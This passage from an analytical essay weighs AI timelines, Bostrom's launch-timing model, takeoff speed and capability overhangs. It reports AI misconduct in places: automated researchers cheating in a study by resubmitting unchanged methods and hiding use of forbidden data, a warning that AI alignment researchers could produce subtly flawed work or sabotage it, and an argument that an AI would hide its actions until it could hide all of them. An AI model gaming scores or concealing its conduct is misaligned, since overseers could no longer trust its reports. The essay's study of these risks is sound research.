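With the latest of those dates, Soares's toy model is close to its threshold, and a year or two could decide the outcome. If AGI follows within a few years of Kokotajlo's milestone, a 25-year chain will be far from complete, and two weeks will make no difference. Under the even spread from 0 to 50 years, losing two weeks lowers the chance of finishing by 0.08 percentage points in either case. But with AGI three years away, that chance is only 6%, so the same loss would remove more than a hundredth of it.

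Soares acknowledged this tension in a footnote, where he said that "decades" of further progress would require timelines longer than his median, but that he expects more time in the cases where humanity succeeds. It is reasonable to plan for the cases in which one's efforts can still matter. But a lost week then matters only in those cases, so the loss has to be multiplied by their probability. Someone who thinks there is a one in ten chance that AGI is far enough away for the slow work to finish should count a tenth of the loss.

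### Whether AI systems can do the slow work faster

The 25-year estimate is for human researchers. If progress is gradual, AI systems that think faster than people will be available before superintelligence, and they might complete the same chain in much less calendar time. The best evidence on this so far concerns a very different kind of alignment research from what Soares had in mind.

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) covers ten known faults of language models, including deception, agreeing with a user's false beliefs, and complying with jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get round a model's safety training. For each fault, five automated researchers built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each read a survey of earlier methods, proposed a way of training the fault out of a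 small model and wrote up the proposal before seeing any results. After a monitoring program approved the code, the automated researcher trained the model for about half an hour on one chip, and a separate program scored the model. All five could see the scores and reuse each other's code in their next attempts.

The score combined three to five public tests of the fault, and a method that failed to improve on any one of them scored zero overall. Chen and colleagues disqualified methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities, barred the automated researchers from copying good behaviour from a stronger model, and held back one test for each fault. On all ten faults, the method with the best score beat the untrained model on the held-back test. The improvements mostly persisted in simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour, and they carried over to models up to 4.7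 times as large.

As a human baseline, 28 researchers with an average of two and a half years in AI safety contributed 30 ideas on seven of the faults. They had up to eight hours for each idea. The best automated method overtook the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. Giving the automated researchers a human idea to start from did not improve their results.

The comparison favors the AI systems. The human researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing a score, while the automated result was the best of about 150 scored attempts, so some of its lead is luck. On three of the seven faults, no human idea that preserved the model's abilities scored above zero, which made overtaking easy. On the other four, overtaking took 8.6 hours. Chen and colleagues say they do not regard this as a direct comparison. They also found cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 runs and excluded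 those runs. Some of the automated researchers had resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance, and others had concealed their use of forbidden data.

Still, the experiment has some bearing on serial time. Five automated researchers made about 150 attempts in at most two days, or about 30 each, one after another. A person who needed a working day for each attempt would take six weeks to make 30. When each attempt builds on the results of the last, AI systems can evidently get through a long chain quickly.

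They could do so because every attempt received a score, usually within an hour or two. Nobody can give a half-formed concept of what a mind is that kind of score. The variety of the automated researchers' ideas also stayed flat or fell slightly while their scores rose, which suggests they were refining known kinds of method more than finding new ones. Chen and colleagues chose these faults partly because public tests for them already existed. They contrast these faults with problems such as getting a model to reveal what it knows, where people struggle to judge whether a proposed solution works.

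*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns that AI systems doing alignment research could produce convincing work with systematic errors that neither people nor other AI systems notice, because much of the research consists of vague tasks whose answers nobody can reliably check. Developers would then wrongly believe that the next system was aligned. The paper sets aside the possibilities that the AI systems sabotage the research or openly fail to find a solution. If the paper is right, AI can shorten the time needed to write down a theory much more than the time needed to find out whether it is true.

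If AI systems do 80% of a 25-year chain ten times as fast and the rest still takes people as long as before, the whole chain takes seven years, including five of human checking and rethinking. If AI systems speed up only half of the chain by the same factor, it takes nearly 14 years. Either would be a big improvement on 25 years, but still too late if AGI follows soon after Kokotajlo's milestone.

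A year with AI systems that can do good alignment research could be worth many years without them. This gives some support to the capability researcher in Soares's imagined dialogue, who wanted to reach the brink quickly and do the safety work there. That plan only works if people actually have a year at the brink.

### Bostrom's case for an early launch

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) asks how long people should delay superintelligence to make it safer if they care only about those now alive. He compares superintelligence to risky surgery for someone with a fatal disease. The surgery may kill the patient, but the disease will if they wait too long. About 170,000 people die every day, so on this view delay does great harm, which Soares's model leaves out.

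His simplest model allows only two choices, launching superintelligence immediately or never. Without it, the average person has about 40 years left to live. With it, Bostrom assumes that medicine could keep everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country. That risk is about 0.07% a year, which gives a life expectancy of 1/0.0007, or roughly 1,400 years. If x is the probability that the launch kills everyone, launching increases life expectancy when

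(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which means that x can be as high as 97%. The result depends mainly on the enormous prize. If superintelligence raised life expectancy only from 40 years to 60, the threshold would be 33%.

The more interesting model lets people wait while safety research reduces the risk. Let p₀ be the probability of catastrophe if the launch happened today, and let it fall at a continuous rate r. Let m₀ be the present death rate, 1/40 a year, and m₁ the death rate after a successful launch, 1/1,400 a year. Bostrom adds the years people can expect to live before a launch at time t to those they can expect afterwards, and finds the t that makes the total largest:

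t* = (1/r) ln[p₀(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)].

If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, the best time to launch is now. The formula gives the following waiting times in years for different initial risks and annual percentage reductions in risk.

| Risk if launched today | Risk falls 1% a year | 5% a year | 10% a year | 50% a year | 90% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
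| 20% | 0 | 0 | 0.7 | 2.6 | 1.3 |
| 50% | 0 | 8.8 | 9.4 | 3.9 | 1.7 |
| 80% | 14.3 | 18.0 | 13.8 | 4.6 | 1.9 |
| 95% | 31.4 | 21.3 | 15.5 | 4.8 | 2.0 |

Both very slow and very fast safety progress favour an early launch. Waiting makes sense only while each extra year removes more risk than it adds through deaths in the meantime. If the risk falls by 1% a year, waiting is no longer worthwhile once the risk is below about 69%, so anyone who starts at 50% should launch at once. If it falls by 90% a year, they should wait until it reaches about 1%, which takes less than two years. Long waits occur when the rate of progress is between these extremes. Even someone who starts at 95% should wait only about 17 years if the risk falls by 0.1% a year, and not at all if it never falls, because 95% is below the 97% threshold.

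In the model, the best launch date can come while the risk is still startlingly high. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 5% a year, the best date is in just under nine years, when launching would still carry a 32% chance that everyone dies.

Bostrom tests how the waits change under different assumptions. If people care less about years in the distant future, the long lives after a successful launch lose much of their value and the waits get longer. With a discount rate of 3% a year, the wait of 8.8 years becomes about 15. If life after the launch is also much better than life before it, people have a reason to hurry again. If people are averse to gambling with their lives, the waits get somewhat longer. The best launch date is generally earlier for people who are old, sick or poor than for those who are young and comfortable, so giving extra weight to the worst off brings the overall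 best date forward.

Bostrom then drops the assumption that safety improves at a constant rate and divides the time into two phases. Phase 1 lasts until AGI is ready to deploy, and phase 2 is any deliberate pause after that. He expects moderate safety progress in phase 1 because researchers don't yet have the system they most need to study. Once they have it, he assumes a few weeks or months of very rapid progress, followed by about a year of fast progress, several years at roughly the old rate and then very slow progress indefinitely. In many of his scenarios, the best pause lasts between a few months and a few years. If people can also choose the length of phase 1, it is often best to shorten it so that the rapid progress starts sooner.

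This is a formal version of the imagined researcher's argument, and it has the same weak point. Bostrom assumes the burst of rapid progress, and offers reasons for it but no measurements. The burst also helps only if somebody pauses. He notes that a leading developer could use up its lead on extra precautions, but puts the present lead at a few months. In a version with safety tests, the best policy is to launch sooner when tests go well and later when they go badly, which again requires decision-makers who will act on a bad result. He says the models alone do not support any particular policy.

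### Who counts

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Haggstrom objects strongly to this analysis. He finds it reckless to study only the interests of people alive today, especially since Bostrom's earlier work stressed the enormous number of people who might live in the future. He calls Bostrom's statement of that restriction a "deniability clause" that lets him present a case for rushing ahead and disown it when anyone objects.

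Haggstrom also argued that the models should count people's preferences rather than their well-being. He thinks most people would not accept even a 1% chance of everyone dying in 2030 in return for living to be a thousand. He wants a solid majority of the world's population to give informed consent before anyone builds superintelligence, and he complained that Bostrom did not discuss consent.

Critics in an online discussion of the paper made similar points and added others. One noted that the surgery comparison leaves out the patient's wishes, since a planner decides for everyone. Another responded to Bostrom's remark that the risk could stand for the fraction of people who die. By that reading, the critic argued, killing 97% of humanity so that the remaining 3% could live for 1,400 years would count as an improvement, because 3% of 1,400 is 42, which is more than 40. Others said that a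 failed launch could leave people in conditions worse than death, and that Bostrom had not estimated the probability that medicine would extend lives without superintelligence.

Bostrom replied that he sees the restricted view as one part of a more plausible mixture of views, not as a complete ethics, and that it is worth finding out what each part implies. He argued that what governments actually pursue is closer to the interests of people now alive than to those of everyone who might ever exist. He also agreed that progress in longevity medicine or in preserving the dead for later revival would make longer waits optimal. He answered the point about people's concern for their children by saying that many also care about their parents, who would gain from an earlier launch.

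That last answer does not deal with concern for people who do not exist yet, and even a little such concern changes the results a lot. One commenter proposed letting people give up 10% of their life expectancy for the sake of all future generations. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by 5% a year, this changes the best choice from launching immediately to waiting about seven and a half years. Bostrom's calculations are sound, and they show that delay does real harm. But the short waits come largely from treating human extinction as no worse than the deaths of everyone now alive, which few people in this dispute believe.

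### A price for delay when survival is what counts

Soares and most of the people he was arguing with care mainly about whether humanity survives and has a good future. For them, ordinary deaths before the launch are tragic but do not count in the same way, because humanity carries on. Waiting still carries a risk on this view, because a nuclear war, an engineered pandemic or some other existential catastrophe (one that ends humanity or permanently ruins its prospects) could happen before superintelligence arrives.

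Let p be the probability of an existential catastrophe caused by AI if superintelligence arrives now, let s be the proportion by which that risk falls with each year of delay, and let h be the yearly probability of an existential catastrophe from anything else. The chance of getting through both dangers, if superintelligence arrives after t years, is

S(t) = e^(−ht) × (1 − p e^(−st)).

Differentiating this at t = 0 gives the value of a short delay, per year:

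sp − h(1 − p).

The term sp is the AI risk that a year of waiting removes. The other term is the new risk that waiting adds, and it includes the factor 1 − p because another catastrophe matters only if humanity would have survived the arrival of superintelligence. Bostrom mentions a 2021 model by Binder with the same trade-off between a background danger that accumulates over time and the one-time danger of launching superintelligence.

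With p = 20%, s = 5% and h = 0.1%, waiting a year removes 1 percentage point of AI risk and adds 0.08 points of other risk. This raises the chance of survival by 0.92 percentage points, or about 0.018 points per week. If the ChatGPT release brought AGI one to four weeks closer, as Christiano estimated, it would have lowered the chance of survival by 0.02 to 0.07 points. The inputs are illustrative, and other plausible values change the answer a great deal.

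| AI risk now (p) | Yearly fall in AI risk (s) | Other risk per year (h) | Value of a year's delay | Value of a week's delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5% | 0.1% | 0.92 points | 0.018 points |
| 5% | 5% | 0.1% | 0.16 points | 0.003 points |
| 50% | 10% | 0.1% | 4.95 points | 0.095 points |
| 20% | 5% | 1% | 0.20 points | 0.004 points |
| 20% | 1% | 0.5% | −0.20 points | −0.004 points |

Delay does harm in the last row because safety improves too slowly to offset the other existential risks. With p = 20% and s = 5%, those risks would have to exceed 1.25% a year for delay to be harmful.

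The same two values lead to an immediate launch in Bostrom's model. His calculation has almost the same structure, but the annual loss from waiting is the ordinary death rate of 2.5%, 25 times the 0.1% used here. Someone concerned with survival would do best to wait until p falls to h/(s + h), or about 2%, which would take 46 years if safety kept improving at the same rate. People who agree completely about the technology can therefore disagree by decades about when to launch it, because they count different losses.

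The hardest input to estimate is s. It has to cover everything that would make AI safer if superintelligence came a year later, including slow theoretical work, better institutions and growth in the number of people working on the problem. Forethought puts past growth in the effective altruism community, from which much of the safety field comes, at 10–25% a year. It also estimates that, provided AI does not take over, the future would be 30–50% more valuable if AI research became fully automated by 2035 rather than 2027. That is roughly 3–5% a year over eight years, on top of any reduction in the risk of takeover.

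Delay alone would bring only part of that gain. In Forethought's scenarios, the date is later partly because AI is harder to improve, which also makes the final stage slower and easier for institutions to handle. Cancelling a capability project would postpone AGI without making it any harder to build. Forethought also values a future with a 2045 date less than one with either earlier date, because it worries about authoritarian influence. It adds that the years just before superintelligence may be unusually dangerous, which would raise h.

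The value of s probably also changes as AI develops. If Bostrom is right about a burst of progress once AGI exists, a week at that point is worth far more than a week now. For example, if the risk starts at 20% and halves in three months, the first week is worth about one percentage point, or about 60 times the 0.018 figure. A capability project that only ends the present stage sooner takes away the less valuable weeks, so the lower figure is about right for it, unless the work it speeds up is serial. A project that shortens the stage after people know how to build AGI could do much more harm by moving the date by the same amount.

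## The interval between understanding AGI and reaching superintelligence

The commenter who asked Soares for numbers cared about the interval between the understanding date and the superintelligence date, whereas people who want more time usually mean more time before AGI. The understanding date is when researchers first know in outline what kind of system AGI will be and how to build it. The superintelligence date is when the first superintelligence arrives.

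Suppose researchers recognise the right design in 2030, build an AGI in 2033 and have a superintelligence in 2035. The interval is five years. The AGI timeline is 2033, and the takeoff lasts two years, because people usually measure takeoff from AGI onwards. These quantities can change separately. If somebody finds the design in 2028 but a lack of chips still delays AGI until 2033, the interval grows to seven years while the timeline and the takeoff stay the same. If AGI slips to 2034 and superintelligence still arrives in 2035, the takeoff shrinks to one year and the interval is still five.

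Before the understanding date, safety researchers have to guess what kind of system they will need to make safe, and they might guess badly. In *Foom & Doom 1*, Steven Byrnes (2025), who studies the brain for clues to how future AI will work, expects the first superintelligence to go on learning while it runs. It might fail a test for a dangerous skill and learn the skill later, so researchers would need different tests from those that suit a model with fixed knowledge. Governments face the same difficulty. Byrnes guesses that a single gaming graphics card will be enough to train such a system to human level. If so, knowing what runs in giant data centres would help governments only a little.

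Some of the slow, serial work that Soares worries about may also have to wait until somebody knows AGI's design. That work would have to be done entirely within the interval. A few extra months could decide the outcome if the work takes about five years, but wouldn't help if it takes 25.

### What a longer interval is worth

The commenter guessed that each doubling of the interval could be worth something like 0.5–1% of the future. One way to read this is that a doubling does as much good as raising the chance of a good future by half a percentage point to one point. If v is the value of a doubling, then changing the interval from L₁ to L₂ is worth

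v × log₂(L₂/L₁).

Suppose a project makes us understand AGI six months sooner and reach superintelligence two months sooner. An interval of five years then becomes 5.33 years, an increase of 0.093 of a doubling, which is worth about 0.05–0.09% of the future. If the project brings both dates forward by six months, the interval stays at five years and there is no gain. If it brings understanding forward by two months and superintelligence by six, the interval shrinks to 4.67 years, and the project does about as much harm as it did good in the first case.

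The same four extra months are worth far more when the interval is short.

| Interval before | Interval after | Value at 0.5–1% per doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 10 months | 0.37–0.74% |
| 1 year | 1 year 4 months | 0.21–0.42% |
| 5 years | 5 years 4 months | 0.05–0.09% |
| 20 years | 20 years 4 months | 0.01–0.02% |

In each row the project also brings superintelligence two months closer. If a year of delay is worth 0.92 percentage points, an illustrative figure, losing those two months would do about 0.15 points of harm. On those figures, the project does net harm if the interval is five years and net good if it is one year. The comparison is rough, since part of the value of delay presumably comes from lengthening the interval.

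The commenter did not explain how they got the 0.5–1%, and the formula gives odd results when the interval changes a lot. Going from one week's warning to five years is about eight doublings, which the formula values at only 4–8% of the future. Anyone who thinks that a week would be hopeless and that five years would give humanity a decent chance must value each doubling much more highly, at least for very short intervals. The figure is more plausible for modest changes to an interval that is already several years long.

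### Whether research can lengthen it

One participant replied that doubling the interval would do harm because the interval is probably negative, meaning that people will probably build superintelligence before they understand what it consists of, unless theoretical work on agents makes progress first. The participant gave the example of a genetic algorithm, a program that tests a population of candidate designs, copies the best ones with random changes, and repeats this many times. If a genetic algorithm produced a superintelligence, people would probably have no idea what pieces had gone into it.

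In this example, people understand the search before it succeeds, since somebody has to write and run the program, but they don't understand how the resulting system thinks. Whether the interval is negative depends on which of these counts as understanding the basic shape of AGI. Understanding the search could be enough for an official deciding whether to shut down the computers, but a researcher checking the system's goals needs to know how it thinks. Neural networks present a milder version of the problem, because engineers know how they trained a network but not much about what it has learned.

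If researchers need the deeper kind of understanding and it would come three years after superintelligence, bringing it forward by six months would still leave it two and a half years too late to help make the first superintelligence safe. The commenter's formula cannot be used to value this change, because a negative interval has no meaningful doublings. Only an advance of more than three years would help, which may be why this participant, like Soares, made an exception for theoretical work.

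Another participant asked why capability research by people who care about alignment should lengthen the interval at all, since it might bring superintelligence forward by as much as it brings forward the understanding of AGI. The answer depends on what is holding superintelligence back. If it has to wait for chips and power stations whose construction doesn't depend on the design, finding the design early barely changes when superintelligence arrives. If hardware is plentiful and only the idea is missing, people will start building as soon as they have it, so both dates move together. The discoverers' good intentions don't change this, except perhaps by affecting how widely they share the design. Sharing it only with safety researchers might give them a head start, but Byrnes points out that secrecy would also rule out public assessments of the risk and most alignment research on the new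 design.

A third participant asked whether people already understood the basic shape of AGI. Even in 2022 it seemed plausible that AGI would consist of very large Transformers trained with something like RLHF. If so, the date of understanding is already fixed, and research can change the interval only by changing when superintelligence arrives. Suppose people understood the basic shape in 2022 and superintelligence is due in 2032. A project that brings superintelligence one month closer then shortens a ten-year interval by a month, which loses 0.006–0.012% of the future. On this view, capability research is harmful by the commenter's own measure, as it is by Soares's.

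Given the last two objections, the argument works only if people have yet to find the necessary design and some other obstacle would delay superintelligence for a while after they find it. Both could be true. For example, language models might lack one important ingredient that turns out to need a lot of hardware. The commenter also had a different method in mind, which was to keep existing systems close to the limit of what is technically possible, so that there is less overhang to release all at once near the end.

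### Gradual and sudden takeoff

The interval's importance also depends on what happens during it. In 2018 Christiano argued that AI would visibly transform the economy before anyone built a superintelligence. He reasoned that shortly before any very powerful system there should be a slightly worse one, which people would already have put to profitable use. He expected world output to double within four years (growth of about 19% a year) before it ever doubled within a single year. He imagined people making decisions about AGI in a world already in upheaval, while others imagined a world much like 2018's in which one group was about to gain a decisive advantage.

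Yudkowsky replied in 2021 that he mainly expected economic growth to stay at about 5% a year until everyone died. He accepted that every invention has some precursor but denied that the precursor must have much effect. For example, an hour before the first nuclear reactor sustained a chain reaction, there was a pile that almost could. He estimated that chimpanzees have at least 95% of the human brain's design, but they have nowhere near 10% of humanity's effect on the world. He also argued that a small change in ability can cause a large change in behaviour, since an AI that can hide 95% of what it is doing has reason to wait until it can hide all of it before acting.

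He also argued that useful AI may have little effect on output because other steps are slow. Scientists could already design a vaccine in a day, he said, so designing one in an hour would achieve little while approval took so long. He doubted that institutions would make good use of a warning, and pointed to the response to Covid, which followed a fairly predictable course. If he was right, even a long interval would help governments less than it would help researchers.

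Christiano's side discounts the chimpanzee example because evolution did not select for economically useful animals, while AI companies are trying to produce useful AI. Yudkowsky answered that the example still shows what is possible, since a modest change to a brain gave it abilities in a huge number of new areas. Christiano also complained that Yudkowsky's view seemed to lead to bad predictions about many everyday events. He thought their views were unlikely to lead to the same predictions about everything until AGI arrived, so he expected to find earlier disagreements that could test them.

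Each view has some support so far. Language models improved over several years, with large investments along the way, much as Christiano expected. But their effect on output has been small. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites a 2026 survey of more than 5,000 executives, nine in ten of whom reported that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, they expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three. That is far below growth of 19% a year, and superintelligence could arrive before any sign of it appears in the economy.

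### Byrnes's case for a very short interval

Byrnes accepts that language models have improved gradually but thinks they will never become superintelligent. He expects superintelligence to come from a different kind of learning algorithm, closer to the one in the human brain. Once such a system does anything impressive enough to look like a step towards AGI, he thinks it may take only 0–30 person-years of research to reach superintelligence. *AI 2027*, a scenario in which language models lead to superintelligence, has millions of person-years of research in the same gap. Byrnes expects the gap to last two years at most, and possibly no time at all, because a single training run could cross both thresholds.

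Language models get most of their ability from imitating human text, which makes them useful quickly but, in Byrnes's view, leaves no clear way to go far beyond what people already know. A brain-like system would have to build its own understanding, as AlphaZero did when it learned board games by playing against itself. Getting AlphaZero to the level of a skilled human took a lot of work, but making it much better than any human took very little more. Byrnes therefore expects that any obstacle that could stop a brain-like system from becoming superintelligent would stop it earlier, before it looked impressive.

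Christiano could argue that developers will use speed, size and copying to make up for a system's weaknesses before it reaches human level, so those advantages cannot all arrive at once afterwards. Byrnes replies that something must then be limiting progress, but he cannot think of anything that would let a system do impressive things and still keep it from superintelligence through hundreds of person-years of experiments.

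One reader objected that language models also have a simple core, explainable in a guide of about 30 pages, but still took many years of research. The same reader questioned whether a new kind of system would have to do without imitation. If developers could train it partly on human text, or combine it with a language model, it would become useful earlier and improve more gradually. Another reader gave about a 3% chance that a small team with fewer than 32 of Nvidia's H100 chips would go from an unimpressive system to superintelligence in under two weeks. That is the extreme version of the scenario, and someone could reject it while accepting a gap of a year or two.

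The objection about imitation seems to me the weakest point in Byrnes's case to answer.

His conclusion depends on the new system getting little from human text until late in its development, and developers would have strong reason to try using that text earlier. But nobody has built such a system, so evidence about language models can't settle how long it would take to get from understanding AGI to superintelligence.

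Byrnes wants safety researchers to prepare while the new design is still obscure, and he studies the brain himself for that reason. But a clear public account of how the brain learns could also let thousands of people start building AGI, and if he is right about the hardware, superintelligence would soon follow.

### How much AI systems speed up AI research

For people who expect language models to lead to superintelligence, the understanding date has more or less passed, and the open question is how quickly the rest will go. Much depends on a feedback loop in which better AI systems help researchers find better algorithms, which in turn produce better AI systems. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* works out when this loop would make progress keep accelerating without any growth in the number of human researchers or the supply of chips. The condition is that

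(return to research) × (response of research to AI capability) × (response of capability to algorithms) > 1.

Each term is an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%. The paper takes the return to research to be about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. It measures capability with an index that the research organisation Epoch AI compiles from many benchmarks, and puts the response of capability to algorithms at about 6.5, so a tenfold gain in efficiency adds about 15 points to the index. The middle term therefore has to exceed 1/6.5, or 0.154, which means each extra point on the index must make AI research at least 15% more productive.

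The paper's rough estimate since the launch of coding agents is 9% per point, which makes the whole product about 0.6. On that estimate, AI systems are speeding up research, but not yet enough to cause a self-sustaining acceleration. According to the paper, the effect has been growing and could cross the threshold soon.

The threshold is sensitive to the inputs. The paper also cites an estimate that algorithmic efficiency, counting every stage of development, improves tenfold a year. If research effort still triples, the return to research is ln 10/ln 3, or about 2.1, and the threshold falls to 7%, which is below the 9% estimate. If instead research effort grows tenfold and efficiency triples, the threshold rises to 32%. The second case is plausible, since OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computation going to internal coding assistance had grown 100-fold in six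 months. In a note for METR (2026), Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham, who co-wrote the paper, call the calibration very loose and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

AI progress could also stop accelerating before it reached superintelligence. Suppose two processes each account for half the cost of training a model, and AI systems can improve only one of them. Even if they reduce its cost to nothing, training becomes only twice as efficient. AI systems might also become extremely good at tasks with quick, clear results, such as optimising code, without improving as much at the wider range of work that superintelligence requires.

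### What the companies report

Most of the evidence on how much AI speeds up AI research is self-reported. In the document that accompanied Claude Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's 2026 models, the company's staff estimated that their productivity had increased roughly fourfold. Technical workers whom METR surveyed put their own gains at 1.4 to 2 times. Anthropic also found that its engineers each merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but lines of code are a poor measure of research progress.

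The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Anthropic found human review of code had become its new bottleneck. This is an example of Amdahl's law, by which speeding up one part of a process helps only until the other parts take up most of the time.

Such surveys warrant caution. METR (2026) reviewed the automated research section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. The staff survey was small, its questions were too coarse, and earlier METR research had shown that it is hard to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. METR also criticised Anthropic for overlooking the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before automating all of it.

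Tests of particular skills are easier to check, though they cover only part of the job. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes CORE-Bench, which tests whether a model can reproduce a published paper's results from its code and data. Models succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had nearly mastered the test 15 months later. But reproducing a result is much easier than deciding which result to look for, and Anthropic notes that public benchmarks cannot show how much AI speeds up AI development.

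METR has tested AI models on a task closer to real research, the NanoGPT speedrun, in which people compete to train a small language model as quickly as possible. So far, 82 successive improvements have made training 33 times as fast. The Decoder reports that METR estimated each further 1% speedup took people about 16 hours of work and cost around $2,500, but stressed that the figure was very uncertain. METR then gave six AI models up to $10,000 each to spend, starting from a record set in March 2026, and they made only small contributions.

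An already highly optimised record is a hard test for AI agents, because people have taken most of the easy gains. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent to a robot that helps to pick apples. It responds to claims that agents can now contribute to research by themselves but take only the low-hanging fruit. If those claims are right, a burst of progress when agents first arrive is little evidence of how long they can keep it up.

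### What full automation might change

Even complete automation of AI research might not make the interval very short. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) asked five current or former researchers at leading AI companies to consider a company that replaced each employee with 30 digital copies, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person. This would produce 900 times as much thinking, but the researchers guessed that AI progress would be only 2 to 20 times as fast. Most of them saw the time and computation needed for experiments as the main constraint.

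If the rest of the way to superintelligence would take ten years at the old pace, a speedup of 2 to 20 times would cut that to between five years and six months. Going from six months to five years takes 3.3 doublings, worth 1.7–3.3% of the future at the commenter's rate. The interviews took place in March 2024 and drew on the interviewers' own professional contacts, so the range is more useful for showing how unsure these researchers were than for predicting the speedup.

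Experiments are one reason why 900 times the thinking would not bring 900 times the progress. Another is that only so much research can be done at once. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, gives the example of a robot factory. No number of engineers could double its productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find, install and test improvements, probably several times over. Standard models of automated research leave out this limit by assuming that doubling the number of researchers always speeds up progress by the same proportion, no matter how many there are already.

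Trammell adds what he calls parallelization technology, meaning tools and methods that let more researchers work usefully at the same time, such as software that coordinates a team of AI agents. If this technology improves at least as fast as the supply of automated researchers grows, the standard prediction holds and progress can accelerate explosively. If it improves more slowly, but still faster than AI technology as a whole, the explosion still happens but takes longer. If it improves only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the rate of progress without making it accelerate indefinitely.

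AIs doing research should be easier to coordinate than human researchers, since new copies can start with the same knowledge and share their records immediately. Trammell expects this to allow a large one-time increase in how many can work together. But copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, and some experiments are long sequences of calculations that extra chips cannot speed up. His argument does not show that these limits will constrain research soon. He says hardly anyone has studied how quickly parallelization technology improves. He suggests giving increasingly large groups of AI agents a fixed period to work on a problem such as NanoGPT, to see when additional agents mostly duplicate each other's work.

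If there are tight limits on how much research can be done in parallel, capability research has its own serial steps, much like those Soares sees in alignment, and the interval will be longer than one would expect from the number of automated researchers. People would have more calendar time before superintelligence, but the same limits would apply to automated alignment researchers, so running a million more copies of them could not make up for a late start.

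## Whether drawing out capabilities early prevents later jumps

An overhang is capability that existing hardware, models or knowledge would allow but nobody has yet drawn out. The commenter who asked Soares for numbers hoped that some capability research could lengthen the interval by keeping overhangs small. If people already get nearly everything they can out of AI systems, further progress requires new chips, money or ideas, but when the overhang is large, a single change might produce a big jump with little warning.

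### Chips, money and unused abilities

A hardware overhang exists when the world has far more computing power than AI developers use. If AI research stopped for ten years while chips kept getting cheaper, developers who then resumed it could immediately train much larger models and run many more copies of them. A commenter on Soares's post had a similar worry, that delaying capability research might lead to a sudden spurt that left no time for alignment. The commenter thought this research was probably slower now than it would be later, with more computing power and a better understanding of the brain.

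Investment can also be held back. Christiano has argued that it would be much better for the training run that first produces world-transforming AI to cost $10 billion than $1 billion. A company that spends $1 billion on a run might be able to spend ten times as much on the next one quite quickly, but a company that already spends $10 billion will struggle to do so.

Existing models may have unused abilities too. Chain-of-thought prompting, for example, can get a model to solve mathematics problems it would otherwise get wrong. The technique requires no retraining or extra chips, and it can spread in a day. Unused abilities can therefore cause a more abrupt jump than spare money can, because data centres take time to build.

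### Christiano's exchange rate

In a July 2023 post, *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities*, Christiano argued for using up overhangs early. He gave this as a reason for ARC Evals to publish more of what it learned about language model agents, which are programs that let a model pursue a goal over many steps. Companies were spending billions of dollars on larger models. If they were spending only millions on agents, he argued, a little more money could greatly improve what AI systems could do. He compared this situation to "dry tinder". In his view, early work on agents would use up easy improvements that companies would otherwise rush to make later, when the stakes were higher.

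The argument has four premises:

1. Somebody will draw out the unused capability sooner or later.
2. Drawing it out now leaves less for a sudden jump later.
3. Gradual progress is safer, because time is worth more once AI systems are powerful.
4. Early use does not attract so much extra investment that it cancels the gain.

Christiano guessed that speeding up AI by one day through better agents would slow later progress by half a day, though he was sympathetic to estimates from 0 to 0.9 days. He also guessed that a day when AI systems are very powerful is worth about twice as much as a day in 2023. By then more people will be working on the risks, they will be able to study failures in systems like the ones they worry about, and governments will have more reason to act.

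If c is the number of days given back and v is the value of a later day compared with a present one, the net effect of a one-day speedup, measured in present days, is

cv − 1.

Christiano's guesses give 0.5 × 2 − 1 = 0, so he breaks even.

| Days given back (c) | How much sooner AGI arrives | Net effect if a later day is worth two | Value of a later day needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 days | +0.8 | 1.1 |
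| 0.5 | 0.5 days | 0 | 2 |
| 0.25 | 0.75 days | −0.5 | 4 |
| 0 | 1 day | −1 | none is enough |
| −0.5 | 1.5 days | −2 | none is enough |

AGI arrives sooner in every row. The argument accepts shorter timelines in exchange for more of the remaining time coming near the end.

The last row matters because c must average zero across all kinds of progress. Christiano explains in a footnote that speeding up everything by a day must bring AGI exactly one day closer. He thought c was above zero for neglected areas such as agents, and well below zero for making chips better or more plentiful. His argument therefore cannot justify capability research in general.

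Buying existing chips differs from improving them. Christiano argued that if laboratories bought every available chip, they could train bigger models the next year. The next increase would have to wait for TSMC, which makes the chips, to produce more, and the one after that would need new factories. He also imagined humanity training GPT-4 for $250 million in 2012, with more researchers and a larger number of worse computers. He thought this would have reduced the risk, because further scaling would have been very expensive and easier to regulate.

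Even so, Christiano was ambivalent about speeding up agents. He tentatively guessed that it would do good overall, partly because people can follow the steps an agent takes more easily than the internal workings of one huge model. One commenter doubted that the field would keep building agents that way and expected developers to train whole systems with reinforcement learning more often, which would make the agents' steps harder to follow. Christiano strongly discouraged anyone from working on agents as a way to improve safety, since capability researchers would make the same improvements anyway.

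Christiano's estimate of how much later time is worth is probably the hardest of his numbers to defend. Soares has said that he knows of no workable plan for reacting when dangerous capabilities appear, and he expects people either to carry on regardless or to have to stop and take another route. If developers carry on regardless, an extra day near the end may be worth no more than a day now. In that case, if Christiano's other guess is right, the trade loses half a day.

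### What he concluded about OpenAI

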